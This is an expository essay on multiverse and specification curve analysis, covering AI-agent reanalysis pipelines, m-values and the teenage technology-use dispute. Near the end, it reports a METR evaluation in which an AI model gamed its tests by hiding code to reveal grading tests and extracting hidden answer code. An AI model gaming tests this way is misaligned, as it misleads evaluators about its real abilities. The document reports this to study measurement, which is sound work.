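Another reanalysis began with a single published specification, from a study of 61 news outlets which found that outlets report more on China when their countries trade more with it. Linde and colleagues varied six decisions, including the keywords that count as a reference to China, the measure of a country's distance from China and the statistical model. All 144 specifications gave a positive estimate, as the original study had, and most but not all of the 95% intervals excluded zero. The reanalysis is a useful check on the original study, but it doesn't cleanly test outside judgement because Chung-hong Chan co-wrote both.

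Olsson-Collentine and colleagues took data from 10 Registered Replication Reports, projects in which many laboratories repeat one psychology experiment using the same protocol, and registered the options for each project before analysing it. They included only choices that they thought left the variables and the statistical model unchanged, such as different rules for excluding participants. Each study typically had thousands of possible results, but only about 30% of the studies had even one significant result in the expected direction. Most of the projects had found average effects close to zero, so a sensible set of options could apparently produce a false positive in some studies but not in most. A researcher with more freedom, for instance to choose controls, might have produced false positives more often.

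### Common practice can be wrong

A set of specifications built from the literature reproduces the field's common practices, whether or not they are sound. According to the review of hormone research, researchers measure the response of cortisol, a stress hormone, as a change score, the area under a curve or a trend over time, and the results often disagree even within one study. Methods for correcting skewed hormone data also vary greatly, although data-based recommendations exist. A systematic review would collect all these methods, including any that the recommendations advise against. Because of publication bias, methods that tend to give significant results may also appear in print more often than their quality justifies.

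Short and colleagues answer that a published method is only a candidate for inclusion. In memory and perception tasks, for example, researchers often report either the proportion of correct answers or d′, a score that corrects for a participant's tendency to say yes. Both are common and defensible, but they measure different things, so a researcher with a defined estimand would keep only one. Short and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum standard for each method, such as a level of reliability, and testing whether the method meets it in the data at hand.

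This answer requires another judgement after the search, to filter out poor methods, because the literature is a better guide to what researchers do than to what they should do. For some purposes, that filter would be a mistake. If a critic wants to know why a field's findings don't replicate, the set should include the poor methods that the field uses.

Panels have a related weakness, because members with the same training can share the same mistake. Short and colleagues describe their consensus as "collective but nonobjective judgment". Panel members may also know less about a dataset than the researcher does, and could miss a flaw like the one in the 11-point scale of femininity. Aczel and colleagues partly address this by requiring a full guide to the data and suggesting that the lead team share its answer to any analyst's question with all the analysts.

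Outsiders aren't always neutral. The researcher often recruits them, and even if she doesn't tell them what to do, she could choose people who share her views. Announcing the eligibility criteria in advance makes this harder, but whoever writes the criteria still influences who is chosen.

### When the author already knows the data

Preregistration assumes that the author doesn't yet know how each option affects the result, but with public data she may know exactly. Someone who had already explored the fertility data could register a plan that counts women who were "dating" as single, knowing that this choice favours the claim about social attitudes. The registration would be genuine, and she would follow it in full.

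New data offer more protection. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues found that a given option had inconsistent effects across laboratories that followed the same protocol, so knowing which outlier rule helped a hypothesis in one sample would be a poor guide to the next. This protection covers only choices that are close to arbitrary. Controlling for a mediator that carries half the effect tends to shrink the estimate in every sample, so an author can slant that choice before collecting any data.

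Aczel and colleagues describe ways to keep analysts from seeing the results when the data already exist. The lead team can give the analysts a blinded dataset, a simulated one or a subset of the real data, and then run the analysts' code on the full data. This works for outsiders who haven't seen the data, but an original author who has already worked with the data can't forget what she knows, which is a strong reason to let someone else choose the options.

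### Time and expertise are scarce

Even a panel that needs only one round of ratings takes months. Aczel and colleagues registered their plan for such a panel in November 2020, sent out the final survey in February 2021 and published in November 2021. Of the 81 experts they contacted, 50 joined and 48 completed the ratings. Their panel produced general guidance for many studies, and few researchers could organise a similar effort for a single paper.

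Researchers in a field can share the work by agreeing once on the options for a common type of data, as CoScience did for its own brain recordings. This works better for routine decisions, such as how to filter a signal, than for choices that depend on the hypothesis. The agreed list would also need updating, or it would become another common practice that nobody questions.

Reviewers have the same problem on a smaller scale, since nobody can check thousands of specifications in an ordinary peer review. They can check the list of options, though. The hurricane grid has 1,728 specifications but only 22 options across its seven choices. A reviewer could read those options, and the reasons for any rejected ones, in an afternoon. She would still need to look for bad combinations and unlisted options. Finding unlisted options takes the most expertise, and some researchers now want AI agents to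 do it because qualified reviewers are scarce.

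## The view that AI agents should set the limits, with separate roles

Checking someone else's set of specifications means finding options the author left out and deciding which of the listed options are sound. An AI agent can do the first job quickly because it can read the data files and code as well as the paper. If the same agent also did the second job, it could drop an option without leaving a record that it had considered it. Gao and Xiao therefore give the two jobs to different agents, in a system they call agentic multiverse analysis. They tried it on ten papers from the archive of a leading management journal, labeled Papers A to J to protect the authors' reputations.

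### Four agents and a rubric

The system starts from each paper's original data and code. An agent records the paper's headline claim, a person checks it, and another agent re-estimates the published results. The process stops unless the new estimates come within 15% of the published ones. For all ten papers, the estimates matched almost exactly.

A new agent then lists the options. It is instructed to include options that look wrong and not to assess whether any option is valid. For each option, it has to name a variable, file or formula in the data, which excludes options that nobody could run. The ten lists each had 138 to 266 options, spread over 10 to 28 decisions.

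A second agent rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid and gives a one-sentence reason. It follows a fixed rubric that turns the three conditions of Simonsohn and colleagues into rules. An option that estimates something other than the quantity in the headline claim gets a label and doesn't count towards the share that supports the claim. The rules on statistical validity exclude, for example, controlling for a variable that the treatment affects.

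They also exclude a common way of calculating standard errors. Suppose a law applies to whole states and a researcher compares thousands of firms. Firms in one state, like the yearly figures in the welfare-state data, aren't independent observations. The rubric requires the researcher to group, or *cluster*, the errors at the level where the treatment was assigned, here the state.

The second agent also builds the grid by crossing the valid options of the four to eight decisions it expects to matter most. It can add some questionable options as flagged extras. The grid must contain 100 to 250 specifications. Before anyone estimates an alternative specification, the second agent fixes the inference method, which is the procedure for calculating p-values. A script then confirms that every option has a rating and that the inference method is written down.

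A third agent writes the code and runs the grid. If a specification can't run, the agent has to record that instead of substituting a similar one. A fourth agent checks the code against the ratings and recalculates three randomly chosen specifications. Across the ten papers, these code reviews found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and 41 other major problems. In one case, the third agent had labelled an invalid shuffling procedure as a randomization test. In another, it had built a placebo test, which should show no effect, in a way that let the real effect influence the result. Gao and Xiao report that the reviewing agent caught both errors before any person looked at the code.

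### What the agents found in ten papers

The agents listed 1,857 options and rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The resulting grids had 1,755 specifications. A specification supports a paper's claim if its estimate has the published sign and p is below 0.05 under the inference method the second agent chose. The last column of the table shows the results of repeating the whole process with another company's model, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

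| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Share supported | Share supported, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | 30% |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | 0% |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | – |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| F, main design | 96 | 100% | 67% | – |
| F, second design | 74 | 68% | 20% | – |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | 6% |
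| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | 38% |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | 46% |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | 0% |

In three papers, the second agent rated the published headline choice invalid. Paper A estimated the effect of a policy change by comparing cases just before and after a single date. Several of its control variables measured things that happened after the change, and two of them jumped at that date, so the policy may have affected them. Without the controls, the typical estimate was about half the published one, but all 216 specifications still gave positive estimates. Paper C clustered its standard errors below the level at which treatment was assigned. Clustering at the assignment level raised the p-value of its published specification from below 0.001 to 0.150. Paper D relied on a subsample defined by a choice people made after the treatment, and this restriction removed nearly all the treated observations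 from the later period.

A good referee could have made any of these rulings, since they apply familiar econometric rules. The agents' advantage is that they apply those rules to every option, including ones the authors never discuss. Five of the ten papers made an explicit claim about robustness that their own data didn't support. One paper reported that clustering at the assignment level did not change its results, but when the agents clustered at that level, every headline specification lost significance.

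The share of supporting specifications can also make a paper's claim look stronger than it is. Paper J's 47% is among the higher figures in the table, but 90 of the 91 supporting specifications failed a placebo test because they also showed an "effect" before the action that was supposed to cause it. Gao and Xiao required such tests alongside the grid, and without them a reader would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the 47%.

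### What a second model changed

To find out how much the results depended on the AI model, Gao and Xiao repeated every step with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in place of the two Anthropic Claude models they had used originally. The two runs gave the same rating to 221 of 334 matched options (66%). They agreed more often on technical matters such as the type of statistical model (74%) than on what to measure and in whom (60%). These figures exclude options that only one run proposed, so they don't measure whether the two lists were equally complete.

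Paper I shows how much a missing option can matter. It compares groups that adopted something at different times, before and after adoption. The treated group was already on a different trend before adoption, and the difference in trend was about as large as the published effect. The share supported was 10% for the Claude agents, which controlled for the trend in every specification, and 46% for the second model, which never listed that control. Neither grid varied this decision, so a reader who saw only one of them couldn't tell that the conclusion depended on it.

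Gao and Xiao report that, in every case they observed, leaving out an option made a paper look more robust. They note that leaving out an option that supports the claim would make the paper look less robust. They recommend pooling proposals from several models.

The runs reached the same overall verdict on six papers. Except for Paper I, the disagreements came from the choice of inference method. Paper H studied a randomly assigned treatment with few groups. The Claude agent chose randomization inference, which shuffles the treatment much as Simonsohn and colleagues' test does, and none of the 180 specifications was significant. The second model chose a wild cluster bootstrap, a resampling method for data with few groups, and 38% of its specifications supported the claim.

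Gao and Xiao then had a third model, GPT-6 Astra, redo only the rating step for four papers. Its ruling on clustering for Paper B matched those of the other two models, and its ruling for Paper H matched the second model's. It found that no available method gave an informative p-value for Paper D, and it did not approve any headline p-value for Paper A. The models' rulings agree when econometrics has a textbook answer and differ when several methods are defensible, which is also when a researcher would most want a ruling.

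Fixing the inference method in advance stops an agent from picking whichever method gives a preferred result, but the method may still be wrong. Agents can also change it after running the grid. For Paper A, the agents tested the whole curve by re-estimating the effect at 172 false dates. The code reviewer found that many of these dates were so close to the real one that the policy change contaminated the estimates, so the agents moved them further away. This lowered the p-values from the two tests of the curve from 0.09 and 0.12 to 0.035 and 0.006. The correction seems justified, but the agents made it after the grid had run, and it brought both p-values below 0.05.

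### What people still decided

People chose the ten papers, reviewed each headline claim before the analysis began and checked the final reports. They also set the rubric, the instructions, the size of the grid and the 0.05 threshold. Nobody changed an agent's estimates or ratings.

Gao and Xiao describe the record of the headline claim as the most consequential human input. In Paper D, the share supported is 78% for one outcome and 7% for the other, so the result depends heavily on which outcome is recorded as the headline. By convention, they took the first column of each paper's main table as the headline estimate. That rule is hard to manipulate, but it gives the original authors some control over what the agents test.

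They don't want anyone to treat the results as automatic verdicts, and they think authors should be able to inspect and dispute an assessment. For these ten papers, however, they kept the identities, grids and full reports confidential. That protects the papers' authors, but it also prevents outside experts from checking whether the 281 "invalid" ratings were fair.

### The same method on 324 finance papers

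Gao and Xiao applied a similar system to 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments. A natural experiment is an event, such as a new state law, that affects some firms and not others, so researchers can compare the two. The rating agent judged 69,189 options and found 52% valid, 27% questionable and 21% invalid. This time the system crossed the questionable options along with the valid ones, and the median grid varied six decisions. The threshold for support was also looser, requiring only the published sign and p < 0.10.

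Of the 324 papers, 306 claimed an effect in a particular direction, and Gao and Xiao analyzed 304 of these. On average, 25% of specifications supported a paper's claim, and the median was 15%. For 23% of the claims, no specification did. Estimates had the published sign more often, in 68% of specifications on average.

The 25% reflects more than fragility. The agents found the original data or code for only 20 papers and had to rebuild most datasets from commercial and public databases. They reproduced the main estimate for 42% of the directional claims. The mean share supported was 41% for those claims and 14% for the rest, where a low figure may only mean that the agents were analysing different data. The system seems able to tell an effect from noise. For the 16 papers that had reported no effect, the mean share supported was 7%, close to the 5% that this rule would produce by chance.

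The rating agent's exclusion of the papers' own choices seems to account for little of the low scores. The agent had excluded at least one of the paper's own options in 259 of the 324 papers, either by rating the option invalid or by holding that decision at another option. When Gao and Xiao put these options back and reran the grids, the mean share supported rose only from 23% to 26% among the 251 directional claims with a second grid. The share rose for 115 claims and fell for 77. Removing the questionable options also made little difference, as the mean was 23% for valid options alone and 24% for the full grids of the same papers.

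The second grids kept the agent's inference method, though, so this check doesn't cover the choice on which the models disagreed most in the ten-paper study. Some evidence suggests that this choice affects whether a claim is supported. For 114 claims, the agents had reproduced the published result using the paper's inference method and could identify the paper's specification in the grid. Under the agent's method, that specification supported the claim in only 81% of cases, and Gao and Xiao attribute most of the shortfall to the change of method. The share fell to 64% among specifications that differed from the paper's in one decision, and to 47% among those that differed in three or more.

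In 50 of the 306 directional claims, changing a single decision moved the share of specifications that supported the claim from at least half to no more than 10%. One of these claims came from a paper on a law that states adopted at different dates. The agent rejected the paper's own estimation method, which used states that had already adopted the law as a comparison group. It kept three newer methods designed to avoid that problem. The share of specifications that supported the claim was 100% with one of them, 81% with another and 2% with the third. The agent's ratings removed a known error, but the reader still needs a reason to prefer one of the three methods.

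### The m-value

Counting supportive specifications shows how often a claim holds up. Miao and colleagues ask instead how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could acceptably have run. Their *m-value*, short for multiverse value, is

m = 2 × min{ P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀) }

where t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an acceptable analysis drawn at random, using the same data. The formula takes the smaller of the two tails and doubles it, as a two-sided p-value does. If 12 of 1,000 equally weighted analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the smaller tail is 0.012 and m is 0.024. A p-value imagines new data and holds the analysis fixed, whereas an m-value imagines a new analysis and holds the data fixed.

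Someone has to declare which analyses T can come from and how likely each one is. Miao and colleagues built this distribution with AI agents, for a survey question about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told some agents to hold pro-immigration views and others to hold anti-immigration views, and gave a third group no view. Each group had 20 runs, and each run fitted 100 specifications, about 6,000 in total. After a separate AI review for major errors, 4,392 remained. The exercise cost about $100.

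They then placed 897 results from 42 human research teams within this distribution. If the human results were random draws from it, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The figures were 13.5% and 1.8%. Statistically significant results tend to lie further out in the distribution, but 40% of the significant human results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

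Another explanation is that the agents didn't try every type of model the humans used. Only about 80% of the human specifications used a type of model that the agents also used. A result from the other 20% could look extreme simply because no agent had tried that type of model.

The declared distribution also affects the m-value directly. In the immigration data, specifications that measured the number of immigrants already in a country tended to give negative results, and those that measured new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Suppose 4% of the analyses of arrivals reach some high result, but only 0.5% of the others do. If the distribution is split evenly between the two measures, the tail is 2.25% and m is 0.045. If 80% of the analyses measure arrivals, the tail is 3.3% and m is 0.066, so the same result from the same data is no longer unusual at the 0.05 level. Miao and colleagues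 say that the m-value is always relative to a declared distribution and that researchers should publish how they generated that distribution.

An unusual result isn't necessarily wrong, either. If most analysts overlook an important confounder, the results of the few who control for it will be in the tail and have small m-values. Del Giudice and Gangestad's worry about a few good specifications among many poor ones applies here too, unless the review removes the poor ones.

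To check whether the distribution depended on the AI system, Miao and colleagues rebuilt it with OpenAI's Codex in place of Claude Code. The two versions ranked the human results similarly, with a correlation of 0.93, and agreed on 93% of the classifications at the 0.05 level. However, even a rule that never flagged a result as below 0.05 would have agreed with the original distribution 86.5% of the time, because that distribution put only 13.5% of the results below 0.05. If both systems flagged the same number of results, 93% agreement means that about a quarter of the results flagged by one were not flagged by the other. The m-value is therefore better for comparing many results than for judging a single result near the threshold.

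### The rubric and the grid are also limits

People wrote the rubric, and it reflects what econometricians care about. It covers clustering and comparison groups in detail but has no condition on measurement accuracy, so two measures of the same outcome could both count as valid even if one were far noisier. Del Giudice and Gangestad showed that a noisy measure can hide a real effect. This could matter a lot in practice, because in the finance study the outcome definition was the most influential decision more often than any other, in 21% of the papers where any decision moved the share supported.

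The agent also limits the multiverse by choosing which four to eight decisions to cross. In the median finance paper, it held about 20 others fixed, usually at the paper's own option. It chose before seeing any estimates, so it could not choose by result. But it also had to guess which decisions mattered, and it could fix an important one, as happened in Paper I.

A second pass could catch many of these mistakes with little computation by starting from the paper's own specification and changing one decision at a time, as drug regulators prefer. With 26 decisions and 215 options, that takes 1 + (215 − 26) = 190 specifications, about the same as the median grid of 192. It would test every option on the list, though not their combinations.

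### Options that no agent proposes

Separating the roles doesn't help when the listing agent misses an option, because the rating agent judges only what the listing agent supplies. In the ten-paper study, both agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 5, so they probably had similar blind spots. Miao and colleagues took more care here and used a model from a different company to review the specifications.

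Models from different companies are trained on much of the same published research, so agreement between them may partly reflect that shared training. In a pilot with 150 agents, Gao and Xiao found that none used an approach that 58% of human teams had chosen for the same kind of question, although the wording of the instructions may have steered them away from it. The finance study also barred agents from reading published critiques of the paper they were analysing, which stopped them from copying a verdict but also cut them off from options that human critics had already raised. Gao and Xiao also don't know how stable the lists and ratings are, because a single rating agent judged each finance paper once.

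Comparing an agent's list of analyses with one made by human experts would be a better test than comparing it with a second model's. BLADE, a benchmark published in 2024, tests AI systems on branching sets of possible analyses that experts have validated. Researchers could use it to count how many of the experts' options an agent finds and how many of its extra options the experts would accept. Miao and colleagues also cite BLADE for evidence that a system's choices vary substantially from run to run on the same data. Gao and Xiao compared their ten lists with another model's but not with an expert list. They call for a broader benchmark that includes robust findings, null results and studies with deliberate flaws, because ten papers are too few to estimate how often the system gives false alarms.

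Having a person review the agent's list afterwards is probably a weaker check. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) used one of BLADE's decision spaces to study how 48 people interpret an AI system's data analysis. People who saw only one analysis, with an extreme result, moved their beliefs too far towards it. Those who saw several analyses relied on the AI less and finished closer to the median result. But when asked what they would try next, participants rarely suggested a specific alternative and tended to stay with the choices the AI had displayed. An expert reviewing an agent's list may do the same, so it would be safer for her to write down her own options before seeing it.

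## How much the result depends on what is in the set

Any two people choosing a set will disagree about some of the options, and the five views differ on how much harm that does. Simonsohn and colleagues think the curves are still worth having, while Del Giudice and Gangestad fear that poor options can hide a real effect. Both can be right, because extra options change the overall result only if they give different answers from the existing options and add enough specifications to matter.

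### The share supported is a weighted average

Suppose a researcher measures an outcome with a good questionnaire, and her other decisions combine in 12 ways. Nine of the 12 specifications support her claim. She then adds a much noisier measure of the same outcome. The noise shrinks the estimates, so only one of its 12 specifications supports the claim. Now 10 of 24 specifications support it, and the share has dropped from 75% to 42%, although the good questionnaire gives the same results as before.

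The general formula is

share supported = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

where n₁ is the number of specifications that use the first measure, s₁ is the share of those that support the claim, and so on for the other measures. Each measure's weight is simply its number of specifications. In a full grid every measure gets the same number, however good or bad it is.

| Outcome measures in the set | Specifications that support the claim | Share supported |
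|---|---|---|
| One good measure | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| One good, one weak | 10 of 24 | 42% |
| One good, two weak | 11 of 36 | 31% |
| One good, two near-copies of it, two weak | 29 of 60 | 48% |

A third near-copy would bring the last row to 38 of 72, or 53%, so a majority of specifications would support the claim again. Someone who disliked the claim could add weak measures until the share approached 8%, someone who liked it could add near-copies until it approached 75%, and both could truthfully report every specification they ran.

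When specifications using two measures are combined, the share supporting a claim must lie between the shares for each measure alone. Before arguing over whether a measure belongs, researchers can therefore calculate the two shares separately. If the accepted measure gives 75% and the disputed one gives 70%, including the disputed one hardly changes the result. In Gao and Xiao's finance study, restoring the papers' own excluded options raised the mean share only from 23% to 26%, but the share rose for 115 claims and fell for 77, so a small change in the mean doesn't show that the result for any individual claim is stable.

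### Counting near-copies

Software can easily find and delete exact duplicates, which give identical estimates. Near-copies are harder. One version of the good questionnaire might leave out a question, and another might cap the highest scores. Their estimates would differ slightly, so a search for duplicates would keep both. Someone then has to decide whether the five measures in the last row of the table are really five:

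- Counting all five gives 29 of 60, or 48%.
- Merging the three good versions into one gives 11 of 36, or 31%.
- Merging the two weak measures into one gives 28 of 48, or 58%.
- Merging both groups gives 10 of 24, or 42%.

Merging any measures whose correlation is above some cutoff, such as 0.9, would combine the reliable measures and keep the noisy ones separate, which produces the lowest of the four shares. This happens because noisy measures correlate weakly with each other even when they measure the same thing. Two measures of the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.25, would have a correlation of only 0.25.

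Reporting the median estimate doesn't avoid the problem, because the median can jump when one option enters the set. Suppose that the good measure gives estimates from 0.20 to 0.30 and the weak ones give estimates from 0.05 to 0.10. The median for the good measure alone is about 0.25. Adding one weak measure lowers it to 0.15, a value that no specification gives. Adding a second lowers it to below 0.10, and also adding two near-copies of the good measure raises it back above 0.20.

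Adding copies of a specification does not change the range of estimates, but a single specification can widen it. The first weak measure widens the range from 0.20–0.30 to 0.05–0.30, and adding good specifications cannot narrow it again.

### Teenagers and technology

The best-documented dispute of this kind is over teenagers and technology. Orben and Przybylski published their specification curve analysis in 2019, using three surveys that covered 355,358 adolescents in total. *Improving Transparency*, the version in Amy Orben's thesis, describes the options in detail. Orben identified three main decisions: how to measure well-being, how to measure technology use, and whether to include a fixed list of control variables.

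| Survey | Measures of well-being | Measures of technology use | Specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk Behavior Survey (US) | every combination of 5 questions, scored in two ways | TV, electronic devices, or their mean | 372 |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | every combination of 13 questions | 11 measures, or their mean | 40,966 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | every combination of 24 questions for teenagers, or of 25 for caregivers | 5 measures, or their mean | 603,979,752 |

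The median estimates were −0.035, −0.005 and −0.032. The first means that well-being is on average 0.035 standard deviations lower when technology use is one standard deviation higher. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. All three curves were more negative than expected by chance, so the later argument was mainly about the size of the association.

Orben ran the same analyses on other variables for comparison. In the Youth Risk survey, the median association with well-being was −0.049 for the mean of the technology measures and −0.042 for eating potatoes. In the British data, wearing glasses had a more negative association with well-being than technology use did. She concluded that the effects of technology use were probably too small to justify a change in policy.

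Orben admitted every combination of questions because earlier researchers had picked and mixed questions from different questionnaires, and she wanted to compare their choices with the alternatives. For social media in Monitoring the Future, the combination that Jean Twenge and colleagues used in 2017 fell at the 12th percentile of the estimates. The full set is well suited to criticising that literature because it includes the choices researchers might have made. But a conclusion about policy needs specifications that measure well-being accurately, and many of these combinations measure it poorly.

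The listing also weighted caregivers' and teenagers' reports in proportions that nobody had chosen. Each extra question roughly doubles the number of possible combinations, so the caregivers' 25 questions give about 33.6 million measures and the teenagers' 24 give about 16.8 million. Caregivers would therefore have supplied two-thirds of the full British grid. To save computing time, Orben ran only 20,004 specifications, using 834 caregiver measures and 833 teenager measures, which cut the caregivers' share to half. The median was about zero for the caregivers' reports and −0.046 for the teenagers' own, so the full grid would probably have given a median closer to zero.

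The smallest set also seems to contain exact duplicates. When a specification uses a single yes-or-no question, taking the mean is the same as recording whether the teenager answered yes to at least one, so 30 of the 372 specifications appear to repeat another.

Orben also reported medians for parts of each set, and they differ a lot. A dash means the split doesn't apply to that survey.

| Specifications counted | Youth Risk | Monitoring the Future | Millennium Cohort |
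|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.035 | −0.005 | −0.032 |
| Electronic devices only | −0.071 | – | – |
| Social media only | – | −0.031 | −0.056 |
| Weekday TV only | −0.012 | 0.002 | −0.043 |
| Teenagers' reports only | – | – | −0.046 |
| Caregivers' reports only | – | – | about 0 |
| With controls | −0.034 | 0.001 | −0.005 |
| Without controls | −0.035 | −0.013 | −0.068 |

The controls made the largest difference in the British data. They include how close teenagers feel to their parents and how they feel about school, either of which could be a mediator if heavy use changes it. But the controls may not account for the whole gap, because Orben dropped anyone with a missing answer. The typical analysis had 11,018 people without controls and 6,566 with them, so the two rows partly describe different teenagers.

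### A different set from the same surveys

Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two co-authors reanalysed the three surveys in 2022. They reproduced the original results with the original options, then made four changes. They looked at specific activities such as social media instead of combining them with TV, analysed girls and boys separately, removed controls that might be mediators, and gave each well-being scale equal weight so that one with many subscales couldn't dominate.

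For girls' social media use, the median estimates ranged from −0.11 to −0.24. Without controls, the square of such an estimate is the share of variation explained, here roughly 1% to 6%. Twenge and her co-authors reported that the association was stronger than the links between girls' mental health and binge drinking, sexual assault, obesity or hard drug use.

No single change accounts for the gap. In the British data, the median was −0.056 for social media alone, −0.046 for teenagers' own reports and −0.068 without controls. In a reply to critics, Orben and Przybylski reported −0.069 for girls and −0.037 for boys. These estimates are all well short of −0.11, so the larger figures seem to need several changes at once. A researcher who changed one decision at a time, as drug regulators prefer, could have concluded that the finding was stable.

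The comparison with potatoes also depended on the set, because it used the average of TV and electronic devices. For devices alone, the median was −0.071, about 1.7 times the figure for potatoes.

Both teams had a position to defend. Orben had publicly criticised Twenge's 2017 paper before starting her own analysis, and Twenge and her co-authors chose their restrictions after the original results were public. Those restrictions have good justifications that don't depend on the results, particularly the removal of mediators. But they also changed the question from whether screen time in general goes with lower well-being to whether social media use goes with worse mental health among girls, and the second association could be substantial even if the first is very small.

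### What the Bayesian reanalysis changed

In *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being*, Semken and Rossell (2022) reanalysed the Youth Risk and Millennium Cohort surveys with Bayesian model averaging. They estimated the association separately for each technology and each outcome, and used the data only to weight the controls and to test for differences between subgroups.

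The analysis of the Youth Risk data covered 1,024 combinations of controls drawn from race, sex, school grade, survey year and body-mass index. Teenagers who used electronic devices for five or more hours a day had 1.88 times the odds of having thought about suicide as those who used none (95% interval 1.76 to 2.00). If 15% of non-users had such thoughts, about 25% of the heaviest users would. Heavy TV viewers did not have higher odds, and moderate viewers had lower odds.

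Semken and Rossell's odds ratio of 1.88 and Orben's −0.071 for devices may describe nearly the same association, although the odds ratio looks much larger. The odds ratio compares the heaviest use with none, while Orben's figure is for a difference of one standard deviation. If one standard deviation is about a third of the full scale, and 15% of teenagers report suicidal thoughts, an odds ratio of 1.88 translates to a standardised estimate of about 0.075. The signs differ because Orben scored well-being rather than distress. For this survey, the weights on the controls seem to have mattered less than separating devices from TV and reporting the result on a different scale.

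The choice of outcome mattered more in the British data. Semken and Rossell paired five technologies with eight outcomes. Teenagers who used social media for seven or more hours a day had 2.72 times the odds of depressive symptoms by their own account, but 0.49 times the odds of serious difficulties by their parents' account. Averaging the two on the logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling and a halving as equal and opposite, gives an odds ratio of 1.15, close to no association. If the set also included two near-copies of the parents' measure, that measure would in effect count three times, the average would be 0.75, and heavy social media use would look protective.

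Parents reported six of the eight outcomes, all in one questionnaire. Semken and Rossell warn about such averages, giving an example in which nine of ten outcomes measure nearly the same thing and so mostly determine the result. They recommend reporting results separately for each pair of technology and outcome.

Weighting by fit can't determine whether to trust the parents or the teenagers, because the two reports are different outcomes. A teenager who feels low might overstate both her screen time and her unhappiness, creating an association in her answers. Parents' reports avoid that problem, but parents may not notice that their child is depressed.

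Even the difference between girls and boys depended on a processing choice. When outcomes were scored from 1 to 10, the association between heavy social media use and depression was 1.1 points weaker for boys than for girls. When Semken and Rossell converted the scores to yes-or-no categories, the difference was no longer significant, probably because the conversion discarded information.

They also showed that a poor specification can produce a false effect as well as hide a real one. They simulated a treatment with no effect and a control that was related to the treatment and affected the outcome. The estimate was about 1 without the control and about 0 with it, and the median was 0.5. The test for the whole curve found an effect in all 100 simulated datasets, while the Bayesian method found none.

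However, this example depends on a causal assumption. Semken and Rossell's formula generates the control from the treatment, as would happen with a mediator. If the control were a mediator, the data would look the same, but the total effect would be 1 and the specification they counted as biased would be the correct one.

None of the three analyses shows that technology causes the differences. Later researchers have avoided some of the disputed decisions by following the same people over time. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* tracked 1,195 young people in Melbourne and compared their social media use in one year with their self-reported mental health in the next. The risk of high depressive symptoms was 6.3 cases per 100 people higher (95% interval 2.7 to 9.9) among those who used it for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than one hour.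 This is described in the study's summary as a "small increase in risk". No set of specifications can settle whether it is small enough to ignore, because that is a matter of judgement.

### Three scores for one AI model

A single decision can matter even more. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the figure depended mostly on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

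| How METR scored cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest. It would make little sense to report the share of the three options that support a claim. Two of the three, or 67%, support the claim that the model can do a 40-hour task half the time. If METR had tried two slightly different ways of excluding the attempts instead of one, the share would probably have been three of four, or 75%.

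The options also measure different things. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can get a passing score by any means, while counting it as failure measures whether it can do the task under the rules. Excluding the attempts is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a high time horizon, which helps explain the very wide interval.

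METR published all three figures and didn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It already had a standard method, so it could have reported only the 11.3-hour figure without breaking its own rules, but readers wouldn't have known how much the result depended on the scoring. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication, although METR states that their review didn't change its conclusions.

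METR judged the model's abilities from evidence outside the three options, namely other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

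## Whether qualified judges agree on what is reasonable

Because the choice of specifications can change a result this much, it matters whether qualified people would agree on which ones are reasonable. If they would, a journal or regulator could give the job to any of them and get much the same set. Otherwise, whoever chooses the judge largely determines the set. Researchers have tested this by letting many analysts choose their own analysis of the same data and by asking reviewers to rate analyses that someone else wrote.

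### The red-card study

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards (ejections) to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had met during their careers. Two raters who didn't know the research question scored the players' skin tone from photographs.

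The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The median was 1.31, so the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Twenty teams found a significant effect in that direction, and the other nine found no significant effect. The teams used 21 combinations of control variables. Apart from the number of games, which every team took into account, only the player's position appeared in more than half the analyses.

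Expertise explained little of the variation in the teams' results. Among the nine most experienced teams, each with a professor who had taught graduate statistics, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the other teams. The estimates varied about as much in both groups.

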